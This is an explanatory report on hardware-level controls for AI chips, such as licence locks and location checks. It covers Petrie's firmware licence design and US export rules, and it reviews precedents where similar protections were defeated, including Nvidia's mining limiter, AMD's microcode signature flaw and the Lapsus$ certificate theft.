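# Can hardware controls on AI chips be defeated, and what international agreements would they need?

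## What are hardware-level controls on AI chips?

Hardware-level controls on AI chips are functions in a processor, or in its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device that starts and runs it), that limit or report who uses the chip, where, and for what. The most discussed proposals are a lock that stops a chip from working without a valid digital licence and a check that reports roughly where the chip is. Supporters mainly want these controls to enforce US export restrictions and, in the longer term, to let rival states verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. For all of them, it is unclear whether the chip's owner could defeat the control and whether enough countries would accept it.

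### The chips and the rules on selling them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, the usual example in this literature, has 80 billion transistors. Developers link many such chips together, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training a leading model. Even so, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect almost all other electronics.

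Very few firms can make AI chips because each stage requires equipment and experience that take billions of dollars and many years to build up. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips, which spreads out design more than manufacturing.

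The United States has used this concentration as leverage. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a government export licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American components, tools or software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, tightened it in October 2023, adding some consumer graphics cards and dozens of countries suspected of passing chips on. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, but the incoming administration declined to enforce it.

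The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also covers chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of arithmetic speed, which is roughly 760 H100s.

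Export controls on AI chips depend on what officials and sellers can learn about a buyer before the chips ship. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose one. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The lack of information also makes the rules broader than necessary, because officials who cannot tell harmless users from harmful ones end up restricting both. Hardware-level controls are supposed to supply the missing information or make the chip less useful to someone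 who should not have it.

### Four kinds of control

A **licence lock**, which the literature calls offline licensing, lets a chip do a set amount of work, then stops or slows it until the owner obtains a new digital licence from a regulator or the chip's maker. This licence is a small file that the chip reads, not an export licence. Similarly, Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. For AI chips, the lock is still a design. Ansari graded twenty mechanisms by readiness and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

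**Location verification** uses timing to check where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them, since no signal travels faster than light. This is the control closest to use. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, needing engineering but no new science, and says versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

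Limits on the **links between chips** are meant to make it hard to combine chips into a supercomputer while leaving them useful for smaller jobs. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so chips that can exchange data quickly with only a few others are poorly suited to it. In the "fixed set" version, the maker links a group of chips at high speed and throttles connections outside the group; one proposal limits those connections to less than one gigabyte per second. In the adjustable version, a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips each chip may connect to. Ansari calls chip-level restrictions of this kind speculative, and they may already be becoming less effective. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.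 O'Gara and colleagues add that a handful of compromised chips could connect groups that are meant to stay separate.

**Usage metering** counts a chip's arithmetic operations, the data it moves in and out of memory, or the ticks of its clock. A government could use the count to check a developer's report. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators currently rely on companies' own figures. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, but Nvidia built them for finding bugs and tuning performance, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can control and reset them. A meter used for enforcement would have to prevent the owner from doing so. Ansari also puts this kind of meter in the research class.

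The measures he finds ready today are mostly outside the chip: billing records at cloud companies, electricity monitoring, inspections, and export controls. The components needed for an on-chip control are much more developed than the control itself.

### What the chip can already do

Those ingredients are standard security features, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur owns an H100 that runs version 7 of its firmware. Nvidia finds a flaw in version 7 and releases version 8.

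Nvidia first has to mark the new file as its own. The company holds a **private key**, a very large secret number, and publishes a matching **public key**. It uses the private key and the file to compute a **digital signature**, a short string of data that it attaches to the file. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature belongs to exactly this file. If a single bit of the file changes, the test fails, and nobody can feasibly use the public key to make a new signature that passes.

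When the chip in Kuala Lumpur powers on, it runs this test before it runs the firmware, a process called **secure boot**. The cloud company could write its own firmware but cannot sign it, so the chip will not start with it. According to Nvidia's own description of the chip, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware also blocks any change to the firmware after it loads, until the next reset.

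Each stage of start-up checks the next, so the chain has to begin with something that no later program can rewrite. This is the **hardware root of trust**, and on the H100 it is built into the chip. The factory also burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key.

Secure boot alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling version 7 to exploit its flaw, because Nvidia's signature on that version stays valid after version 8 comes out. **Rollback protection** prevents this with a counter that can only increase, which a designer can build by blowing tiny fuses one after another. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip rejects version 7 even though its signature is valid.

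**Attestation** lets a regulator check which firmware a chip is running. The regulator sends a new random number. The chip measures its firmware, attaches the random number, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the one in its fuses. A verification service then compares the measurements with those of known good versions. Because the random number is new each time, the company cannot reuse an old clean report. The regulator learns only which chip signed the result and which firmware it runs. The result alone does not reveal the chip's location, its current owner or the model it is training.

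Finally, the chip offers a **trusted execution environment**, a sealed area that keeps programs and data out of reach of the rest of the machine and its administrators. A hospital could rent the chip in Kuala Lumpur and process patient records without the cloud company reading them. The environment might also protect a meter or the program that answers location checks.

### The owner holds the chip

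Most current uses of these features protect someone who wants the protection. On an iPhone, for example, they deter thieves. A hardware-level control on an AI chip instead restrains the party that has the chip in its building. The company in Kuala Lumpur can work on the device in private for as long as it likes, hire specialists, and buy spare chips for them to ruin while they learn. Anti-cheating hardware for video games also restrains an unwilling owner, but defeating it brings no military advantage.

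Commercial chip security falls well short of protecting against a hostile owner. Nertney lists the attacks that the H100's sealed mode should withstand, including software attacks, rollback and basic physical attacks such as eavesdropping on the connectors. The mode does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". That limit is sensible for a cloud service, but it excludes much of the danger from a hostile owner. The tools for such attacks are also getting easier to obtain. O'Gara and colleagues note falling prices for electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for ion-beam machines, which can alter them.

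How much protection a chip needs depends on its owner. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner will spend little on an attack and fears being caught; a cloud company that needs Nvidia's goodwill for its next order probably fits. A covert adversary will spend heavily but still needs to keep the attack secret. An open adversary will spend heavily and does not care who knows. The threat of an inspection can deter the first two, but not a government that has already decided to break the rules openly.

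### Preventing, detecting, raising the cost

Arguments over whether these controls "work" often run together three different aims.

One aim of these controls is to prevent forbidden use outright. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of one of the more ambitious designs, says that any technically viable way around the check, even highly sophisticated tampering, must leave the device permanently unusable. A single bypass that leaves a chip working is enough to show that a design fails this standard.

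Detecting violations is a less demanding goal than preventing them. A location check can show a regulator that a chip sold to Malaysia has stopped responding or is responding from too far away. The smuggled chip can still compute, but the regulator can refuse the buyer's next order. Tamper-evident hardware also helps with detection because it shows inspectors traces of interference, whereas tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for international agreements. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot make it physically impossible. The argument is persuasive where inspectors have access, but much less so for chips that have disappeared into a country that doesn't admit them.

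A lock that fails to prevent tampering can still make it expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that defeating the lock takes $5,000 of skilled labour per chip. Someone who wants 100,000 working chips would have to spend $500 million, and would also face delay and the risk of a leak. This holds only if the labour must be repeated for each chip. If the first success produces a file that anyone can copy, unlocking the next chip costs almost nothing, so the number of chips that one attack opens matters as much as whether the attack is possible.

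### From proposal to design

Governments have tried to enforce policy through chips before. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decrypt phone calls. It failed because of privacy objections and technical weaknesses, and people who propose controls on AI chips still have to explain how theirs differ.

Current interest in these controls began with export policy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules in October 2023, it also asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating without current firmware and,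 where the rules required one, a current licence. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop the necessary security in 18 months to four years. Also in 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which developed two of the ideas described above, offline licensing and the fixed set.

More ambitious schemes followed within months. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the chip's instructions and data traffic and apply rules that the parties to an agreement could later change. Petrie has also designed an alternative without an enclosure, which spreads thousands of small locks across the chip. Each lock controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs regular authorisation.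 According to Ansari, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In his view, an enclosure is easier to harden but gives an attacker a single target, while scattered locks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip's whole surface. Adapting the counters already on the chip would be the cheapest option, though he considers it the weakest.

Other researchers propose doing some of the verification outside the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, outlines a scheme to install separate, narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres, and judges it achievable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Legislators have pursued a more immediate goal, verifying where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, which would require a way to do this, was one of three chip-security bills in contention for the annual US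 defence act in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Any control that requires new chips would take years to have much effect. On top of the years of development, Ansari allows about four more before enough of the new chips are in use to matter, and every chip sold in the meantime lacks the feature. A control that could be added to existing chips through a firmware update is appealing largely because it would avoid this delay. CNAS suggested such an update as a first step, in the form of an early licence lock for exports to places where diversion is likely.

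## How would a licence lock on a chip work?

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed public plan for a licence lock that a firmware update could deliver. Petrie aimed for the simplest version that could work. It should cause approved owners little trouble, make the chip as hard as possible for anyone else to use, and be ready within a year, ideally on chips already sold. The lock turns a chip on or off but does not restrict what the chip computes.

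### From start-up to shutdown

A licence in this design is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of one chip, and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the clock that paces the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the matching public key is stored in the chip's firmware.

Take the H100 in Kuala Lumpur again, and suppose that it has already used six licences. The company sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, which approves the request and returns licence number 7, good for 10¹⁵ cycles. The lock then works as follows:

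1. The chip powers on, and secure boot checks the firmware, including the part that handles licences.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence. If there is none, it reports an error, and the chip does no computing until someone supplies one.
3. The firmware tests the licence it has found. The identity number must match the chip's, the licence number must be higher than 6, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must fit the regulator's public key.
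4. The firmware records licence 7 as used. It does this before any work starts, so the company cannot get the licence back by cutting the power.
5. The firmware adds 10¹⁵ cycles to the chip's allowance, and the chip runs normally.
6. The allowance falls with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware returns to step 2.

The signature stops the company from writing its own licences. The identity number stops it from running a thousand chips on one licence, and the licence number stops it from running one chip on the same licence forever.

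Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already track them and because they are a good proxy for running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. Most AI chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could also compare them to catch tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show what the chip is doing, so an hour of reading hospital scans uses up as much of the licence as an hour of training a dangerous model.

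The chip never has to connect to the regulator, so the literature calls this *offline* licensing. A company with an isolated data centre could email a list of identity numbers and load the returned files by hand. Petrie thinks a regulator should decide who gets a licence, since a chip maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity, but the maker's servers could deliver the files.

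If the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, anyone who can sign firmware can replace it. Whoever holds Nvidia's signing key could therefore override the regulator in practice. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that stores the public key in memory nobody can modify. Nobody could then replace the key, but if the regulator's private key leaked, the regulator would have no easy way to switch to a new one.

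### How long a licence lasts

At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example licence lasts about a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Nvidia lists a base speed of 1.125 GHz and a top speed of 1.755 GHz for one version of the H100. The same licence would last 10.3 days at the lower speed and 6.6 days at the higher, so an owner who slowed the chip could use it for longer but would get no extra cycles.

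Recording used licences is hard because an owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory. The company could copy the memory while licence 7 was still unused, then restore the copy a week later and use the licence again. Signing the record would not help, because the old record also has a valid signature. Petrie therefore prefers eFuses, the tiny one-way fuses that can also hold the counter for rollback protection. Reloading old data does not reset a fuse. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare.

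Suppose the H100 has 100 spare bits and each licence burns one. Week-long licences would then run out after 681 days, or just under two years. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator stays in service for around three years, so this chip would lock permanently with more than a third of its working life left. Longer licences solve that problem:

| Cycles per licence | Duration at 1.7 GHz | Chip's life with 100 spare bits | Chip's life with 10 spare bits |
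|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 1.9 years | 68 days |
| 5 × 10¹⁵ | 34 days | 9.3 years | 11 months |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 136 days | 37 years | 3.7 years |

Longer licences slow the regulator's control, because it cannot recall a licence once the chip has accepted it and can only decline to issue the next one. If smugglers take a chip that has just accepted a new licence, they can use it for a week under the shortest licence in the table and for four and a half months under the longest. With only ten spare bits, a regulator that wanted the chip to last three years would have to issue licences of nearly four months.

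Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's design the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off, so every start requires a new licence and uses up another fuse. A hundred fuses allow at most a hundred starts, however long each licence is. Over three years that is an average of one start every 11 days, which might not be enough for a machine that needs repairs and firmware updates. To keep its allowance through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot.

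### A new signature at every start

Petrie also describes a version for chips without such memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number and puts it into a request. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the reply contains the number it just generated, then enables a set amount of work.

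As with attestation, the fresh number makes an old reply useless. If today's request contains 48213 and yesterday's reply contains 90377, the chip rejects the reply even though the regulator signed it. Actual numbers would be long enough that they would almost never repeat. The chip no longer needs a permanent list of used licences, so it burns no fuses. The company also cannot stockpile licences for future starts, since it doesn't know which numbers the chip will generate.

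In this version, the regulator must respond every time a chip starts. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 chips, the regulator would receive 100,000 requests, and all of those chips would sit idle if the regulator's server were down. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign requests from pre-approved chips immediately. That would keep delays short, but automatic signing probably means keeping the private key on a system connected to the internet, where it is easier to steal. A data centre isolated from the internet would need someone to carry requests out and replies in.

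### What the lock depends on

Both versions rely on security features that have to work against the chip's owner. Public documents confirm some of them for the H100.

| The lock needs | What happens without it | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The owner installs firmware that has no lock | Nvidia documents it |
| Rollback protection | The owner reinstalls firmware from before the lock | Nvidia documents it |
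| Memory the owner cannot rewrite | Old licences work again, unless each start needs a new signature | Rollback protection implies it; spare capacity unknown |
| A fixed device identity | One licence runs many chips | Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip |
| An honest meter | The chip keeps running past its allowance | Counters exist, but the user can reset them |
| Secret signing keys | An attacker forges licences or firmware | Depends on how Nvidia and the regulator guard their keys |

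The evidence for the first two is good. Petrie quotes a product brief from March 2024 in which Nvidia lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" among the H100's features. Nvidia also says that the H100's generation, Hopper, was the first with a root of trust on the chip itself, and that the two generations before it added ways to revoke old firmware. For customers who use Hopper's security mode, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This is weaker evidence, because the phrase could mean either that the hardware blocks the old version or that Nvidia won't help customers who install it.

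Petrie infers the third feature from the second, since a chip that rejects old firmware must store the oldest acceptable version somewhere the owner cannot change. The inference is sound, but he says it is unclear how much room remains there for recording licences, and the arithmetic above depends on that number. The H100 also has an 8-megabit chip for its start-up firmware, which would have ample space but is unsuitable because it can be rewritten.

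The meter and the shut-off are the least certain parts. To protect the meter, Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they differ. The firmware must also compare the meter with the allowance often, so he would tie that check to operations the chip performs constantly and cannot easily skip. He writes only that defences against an attack on the shut-off will depend on how the maker implements it. The shut-off has no published design because the relevant details of Nvidia's chips are not public.

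No chip feature can remove the risk that someone steals the signing keys. A thief with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, and a thief with Nvidia's could sign firmware that has no lock. An employee at the chip maker could also defeat the lock by hiding a back door in an official firmware release. An accidental flaw in a signed release could open the lock too, until owners install a corrected version and raise the rollback counter. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which matters more for agreements between rival states. He also wants outside researchers to attack the design before its release, and rewards for anyone who privately reports a flaw.

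### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

RAND's version, which came a little earlier, leaves more choices open. It combines a licence, a meter, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when the licence runs out. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the meter could count something other than clock cycles, such as energy or traffic between chips. Counting traffic would single out jobs that run across many chips, such as training a large model. The throttle could slow only one function, such as memory transfers.

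In the version Ansari reports, RAND's chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. A smuggler with 100,000 unlicensed chips would have, at best, the power of 1,000 licensed ones, while still paying to buy, house and cool all 100,000. That is nearly as discouraging as a complete shutdown. A slowdown is also less disruptive for a legitimate owner whose renewal is late, because staff can presumably still test the chip. Neither a slowdown nor a shutdown works if the owner can disable the lock.

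### Intel On Demand

RAND compared its lock to Intel On Demand, a scheme that let owners of Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay to switch on extra built-in circuits, such as ones that speed up moving data. They could pay once or according to use.

The mechanism closely resembles Petrie's. According to documentation in the Linux kernel (2022), the core of the Linux operating system, an operator loads a key certificate and then a licence into memory on the processor. The hardware uses the certificate to check the licence and changes the processor's settings if the check succeeds. The feature becomes fully active after a complete restart.

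According to Intel's technical files (2022), each licence contains its own number and the number of one processor. The count of installed licences only goes up, as does a meter that records how long the processor has had power. Because memory is finite, the processor raises a warning when its licence store reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of its update limit. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists error messages for a licence for the wrong processor, a licence already installed, and a processor with no space left. An attestation service let outsiders check the licence and meter records.

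On Demand shows that a major manufacturer can ship processors that check signed, device-specific licences. It provides much less evidence about whether those checks would withstand a hostile owner, because a customer who didn't pay still had a working processor and a successful attack would have cost Intel only some revenue. Intel's files also describe the meter as a record of use rather than an allowance that stops the processor when it runs out.

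Customers also disliked Intel's scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports complaints that buyers were paying twice for circuits already inside their processors, and doubts that the scheme ever became popular. Intel archived the project's public files on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and appears to have abandoned the scheme. Ansari's 2026 review still repeats RAND's comparison with a "commercially viable" product, but that description now looks too generous. Buyers of AI chips might resent a lock even more, since it would control the whole chip and give them nothing in return unless it also allowed sales that export rules would otherwise block.

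### Stockpiles and chips already sold

In Petrie's main design, a licence covers a set number of cycles and has no expiry date, so an unused one stays valid. If the company in Kuala Lumpur saved 20 week-long licences for each chip, it could keep computing for about 20 weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. The random-number version largely avoids this weakness.

Petrie proposes making the company prove, through attestation, that it has used its earlier licences before it gets more. The regulator could then cap the number outstanding. If it allowed one in use and one in reserve, a cut-off would take full effect within about two weeks of running time. But a tight cap makes it more likely that a late renewal would interrupt an honest owner's work. Petrie wants chips to store several licences to prevent this, which would let a dishonest owner hoard them. Attestation reports would also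 need to include licence use, and Petrie does not establish that current reports do.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Nvidia could load the lock onto new chips at the factory and raise their rollback counters so that older firmware no longer runs. For an older chip, the owner has to install the update and raise the counter, and an owner who plans to break the rules has good reason not to. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where governments can do so. Elsewhere, the US could make the update a condition of a "presumption of approval", under which officials normally grant an export licence for the next purchase. Nvidia could also make its warranty depend on the update. Attestation would then confirm that each chip had the new firmware and that its counter had gone up.

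Those incentives could influence a cloud company that values its warranty and expects to buy from Nvidia again. They would have little effect on a smuggler, who buys through shell companies and has no warranty to lose. Chips that smugglers moved before the update would keep running on the old firmware, so the lock could do much more to prevent future diversion than to stop the use of chips already smuggled.

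Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware team could build a proof of concept for a licence lock in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the lock does not have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. He made these rough estimates without access to the chips' internal designs, and he assumed the maker was willing to do the work. As of April 2026, Ansari still listed such off-switches among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

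## Can altered firmware remove the lock?

Nobody has built a licence lock for AI chips yet, so the evidence on altered firmware comes from other products that rely on the same protection, which is to run only code signed by the maker. That protection has failed several times, and nobody in the cases below had to work out the maker's private key from its public key.

Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur wants its H100 to run without the lock. Any of these weaknesses would be enough:

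- The chip accepts unsigned code, because the start-up check is missing or skips one of the programs that the chip loads.
- The check has a flaw, so the chip asks for a signature but accepts a forged one.
- Nvidia signs a bad version, which either has a bug that lets the owner skip the licence test or leaves the test out.
- The chip takes back an old version from before the lock, whose signature is still valid.
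- A thief or an Nvidia employee uses the company's signing key to approve unrestricted firmware.

Nvidia appears to have blocked simple attempts to run unsigned code on the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how the chip starts and found that a dedicated security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the main control firmware before launching it. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced this together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages because most of the system is closed. Their experiments tested whether data leaked while travelling between the computer's main processor and the H100, so they do not settle whether an owner could install altered firmware.

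Nvidia's secrecy slows outsiders who would report a flaw, but it would probably do less to stop a government laboratory. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who doubts these controls would hold, expects state attackers to extract the firmware, search it for bugs, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. He adds that programmers usually write such firmware in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often exploitable.

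### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent is a limit that Nvidia put on its consumer graphics cards. Computers that "mine" a cryptocurrency compete to find a winning number by making vast numbers of guesses, called hashes, and a higher hash rate earns more coins. Miners of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, were buying up cards that Nvidia had designed for games. In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060, the software through which a computer controls the card, would check for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia later sold cards with this limit under the label Lite Hash Rate.

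According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining. The company then changed its statement to say that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented removal.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit by giving developers and Windows testers a driver with internal code that disabled it. The first reports suggested that owners also had to modify the card's firmware, but *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (bit-tech, 2021) reports that the German site HardwareLuxx got a better result by installing Nvidia's driver unchanged. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it.

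Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that it had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. Part of the limiter still worked, so only the main card in each computer ran at full speed. The driver was also for Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux.

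Nvidia revised the limiter and in May extended it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. On 15 August an update to the mining program NBMiner partly defeated the new version. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) describes a rise from 50% to between 68% and 70% of the card's full mining speed, so the update recovered at most two-fifths of the lost speed. Other miners used the spare capacity to mine a second currency alongside Ethereum.

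The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a full unlock for most of the cards on 7 May 2022. Two newer models had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash got those to 90% of full speed later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). Nvidia dropped the limiter that autumn, about a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

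Testers measured these changes in millions of hashes per second (MH/s):

| Date | What lifted the limit | Card | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's development driver | RTX 3060 | 21.7 | over 41 |
| August 2021 | NBMiner | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's QuickMiner | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108–110 |
| Autumn 2022 | Nvidia's ordinary driver | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | over 103 |

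The August figures come from a Twitter user's test reported in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (Klotz, 2021). NiceHash put that card's full speed at about 60 MH/s, so 40.5 MH/s is about 68% of full speed, which fits NBMiner's claim. The May 2022 test is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The last row is from PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's testers had to use Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum that people could still mine.

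### How much of this applies to a licence lock?

The limiter was harder to get right than a licence lock would be, because it had to detect one kind of work among everything a programmable card can do, without slowing down games. Mining two currencies at once exploited this weakness, because the limiter did not restrict most other currencies. NBMiner and QuickMiner were ordinary applications, and NiceHash's later release required a recent official Nvidia driver. They probably worked by preventing the limiter from detecting the mining, without altering Nvidia's signed firmware. A chip without a valid licence would not run any job, so disguising the job would not help.

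The driver mistake of March 2021 is more worrying for a licence lock, since it had nothing to do with recognising mining. A chip that runs any software with its maker's signature will run it even if the maker has made a mistake in it. Nvidia was also in a stronger position in 2021, because the RTX 3060 had the limiter from its first day on sale and no signed driver lacked it until the mistake. But every firmware version that Nvidia has released so far for the H100 has a valid signature and no licence lock. If an update added a lock, only the rollback counter would keep those versions out.

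Breaking a lock on AI chips would also bring a much larger reward than breaking the mining limiter. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 running at full speed earned about $5 a day, so the limiter cost its owner around $2.50 a day. Miners also had legal alternatives, such as mining other currencies or buying the cards Nvidia made for mining. A locked H100 does no work, and a buyer barred by export rules may have nowhere else to get the same computing power.

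Even so, the revised limiter kept most of the affected cards below full speed on Ethereum for almost a year. A similar delay would have some value for export controls, especially if each new generation of chips had a better lock. But if a lock were broken after one year, someone who had bought the chips at launch could use them without restriction for the remaining two years of their typical service life.

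### AMD's faulty signature check

None of the reported attacks on the mining limiter depended on forging Nvidia's signature. Google researchers did, however, forge the signature of AMD, the other large American designer of graphics and server chips. AMD's processors contain microcode, low-level instructions that govern how the processor carries out each command, which AMD can correct with signed updates. In September 2024 the researchers told AMD that its processors would also accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

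*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation of the flaw in AMD's signature check. A signature normally covers a short digest of a file, not the whole file, so the check is secure only if nobody can make a second file with the same digest. AMD computed the digest with a function meant for a different purpose, and that function was secure only while a key inside the processor stayed secret. All the processors had to share that key, so one exposed copy was enough to defeat the check on every processor that used it. The key was an example that had already been published, and AMD had reused it from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth.

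According to AMD's bulletin, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal trying to break into a cloud company from outside, but it doesn't protect a licence lock, because the attacker is then the machine's owner, who already has those rights.

The faulty check was also in read-only memory, which even AMD cannot rewrite, so the company had to supply a corrected check that loads early in start-up, before anyone can install tampered microcode. If an AI chip had a similar flaw in its root of trust, its maker could not remove the flaw from finished chips and would have to rely on updates to work around it.

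AMD's flaw affected general-purpose processors, so it isn't direct evidence about the quality of Nvidia's check. But a leading chip company made an elementary error in the same kind of protection, and the error survived for several generations. That makes it hard to treat "secure boot" in a product brief as proof that a lock would hold.

### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, the group threatened to publish what it had stolen unless Nvidia removed the mining limit. It also threatened to release its own way around the limit, but apparently didn't before police arrested several suspected members.

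The material that Lapsus$ leaked included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which let their holder sign software as if it came from Nvidia. Criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, yet Windows still accepted them for drivers, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports. Windows did so because Microsoft had decided in 2015 to keep accepting drivers with older certificates so that old devices would still work. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* says that all the malware seen at that point used the one that expired in 2014.

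These certificates were for Windows drivers and programs. The reports do not mention the keys that sign firmware inside Nvidia's chips, so the theft is not evidence that anyone could have loaded altered firmware onto an H100. But the thieves also took source code, which would help anyone looking for flaws. Their motive was a limit on hobbyists' mining income, and a key that could unlock AI chips would attract much more capable thieves.

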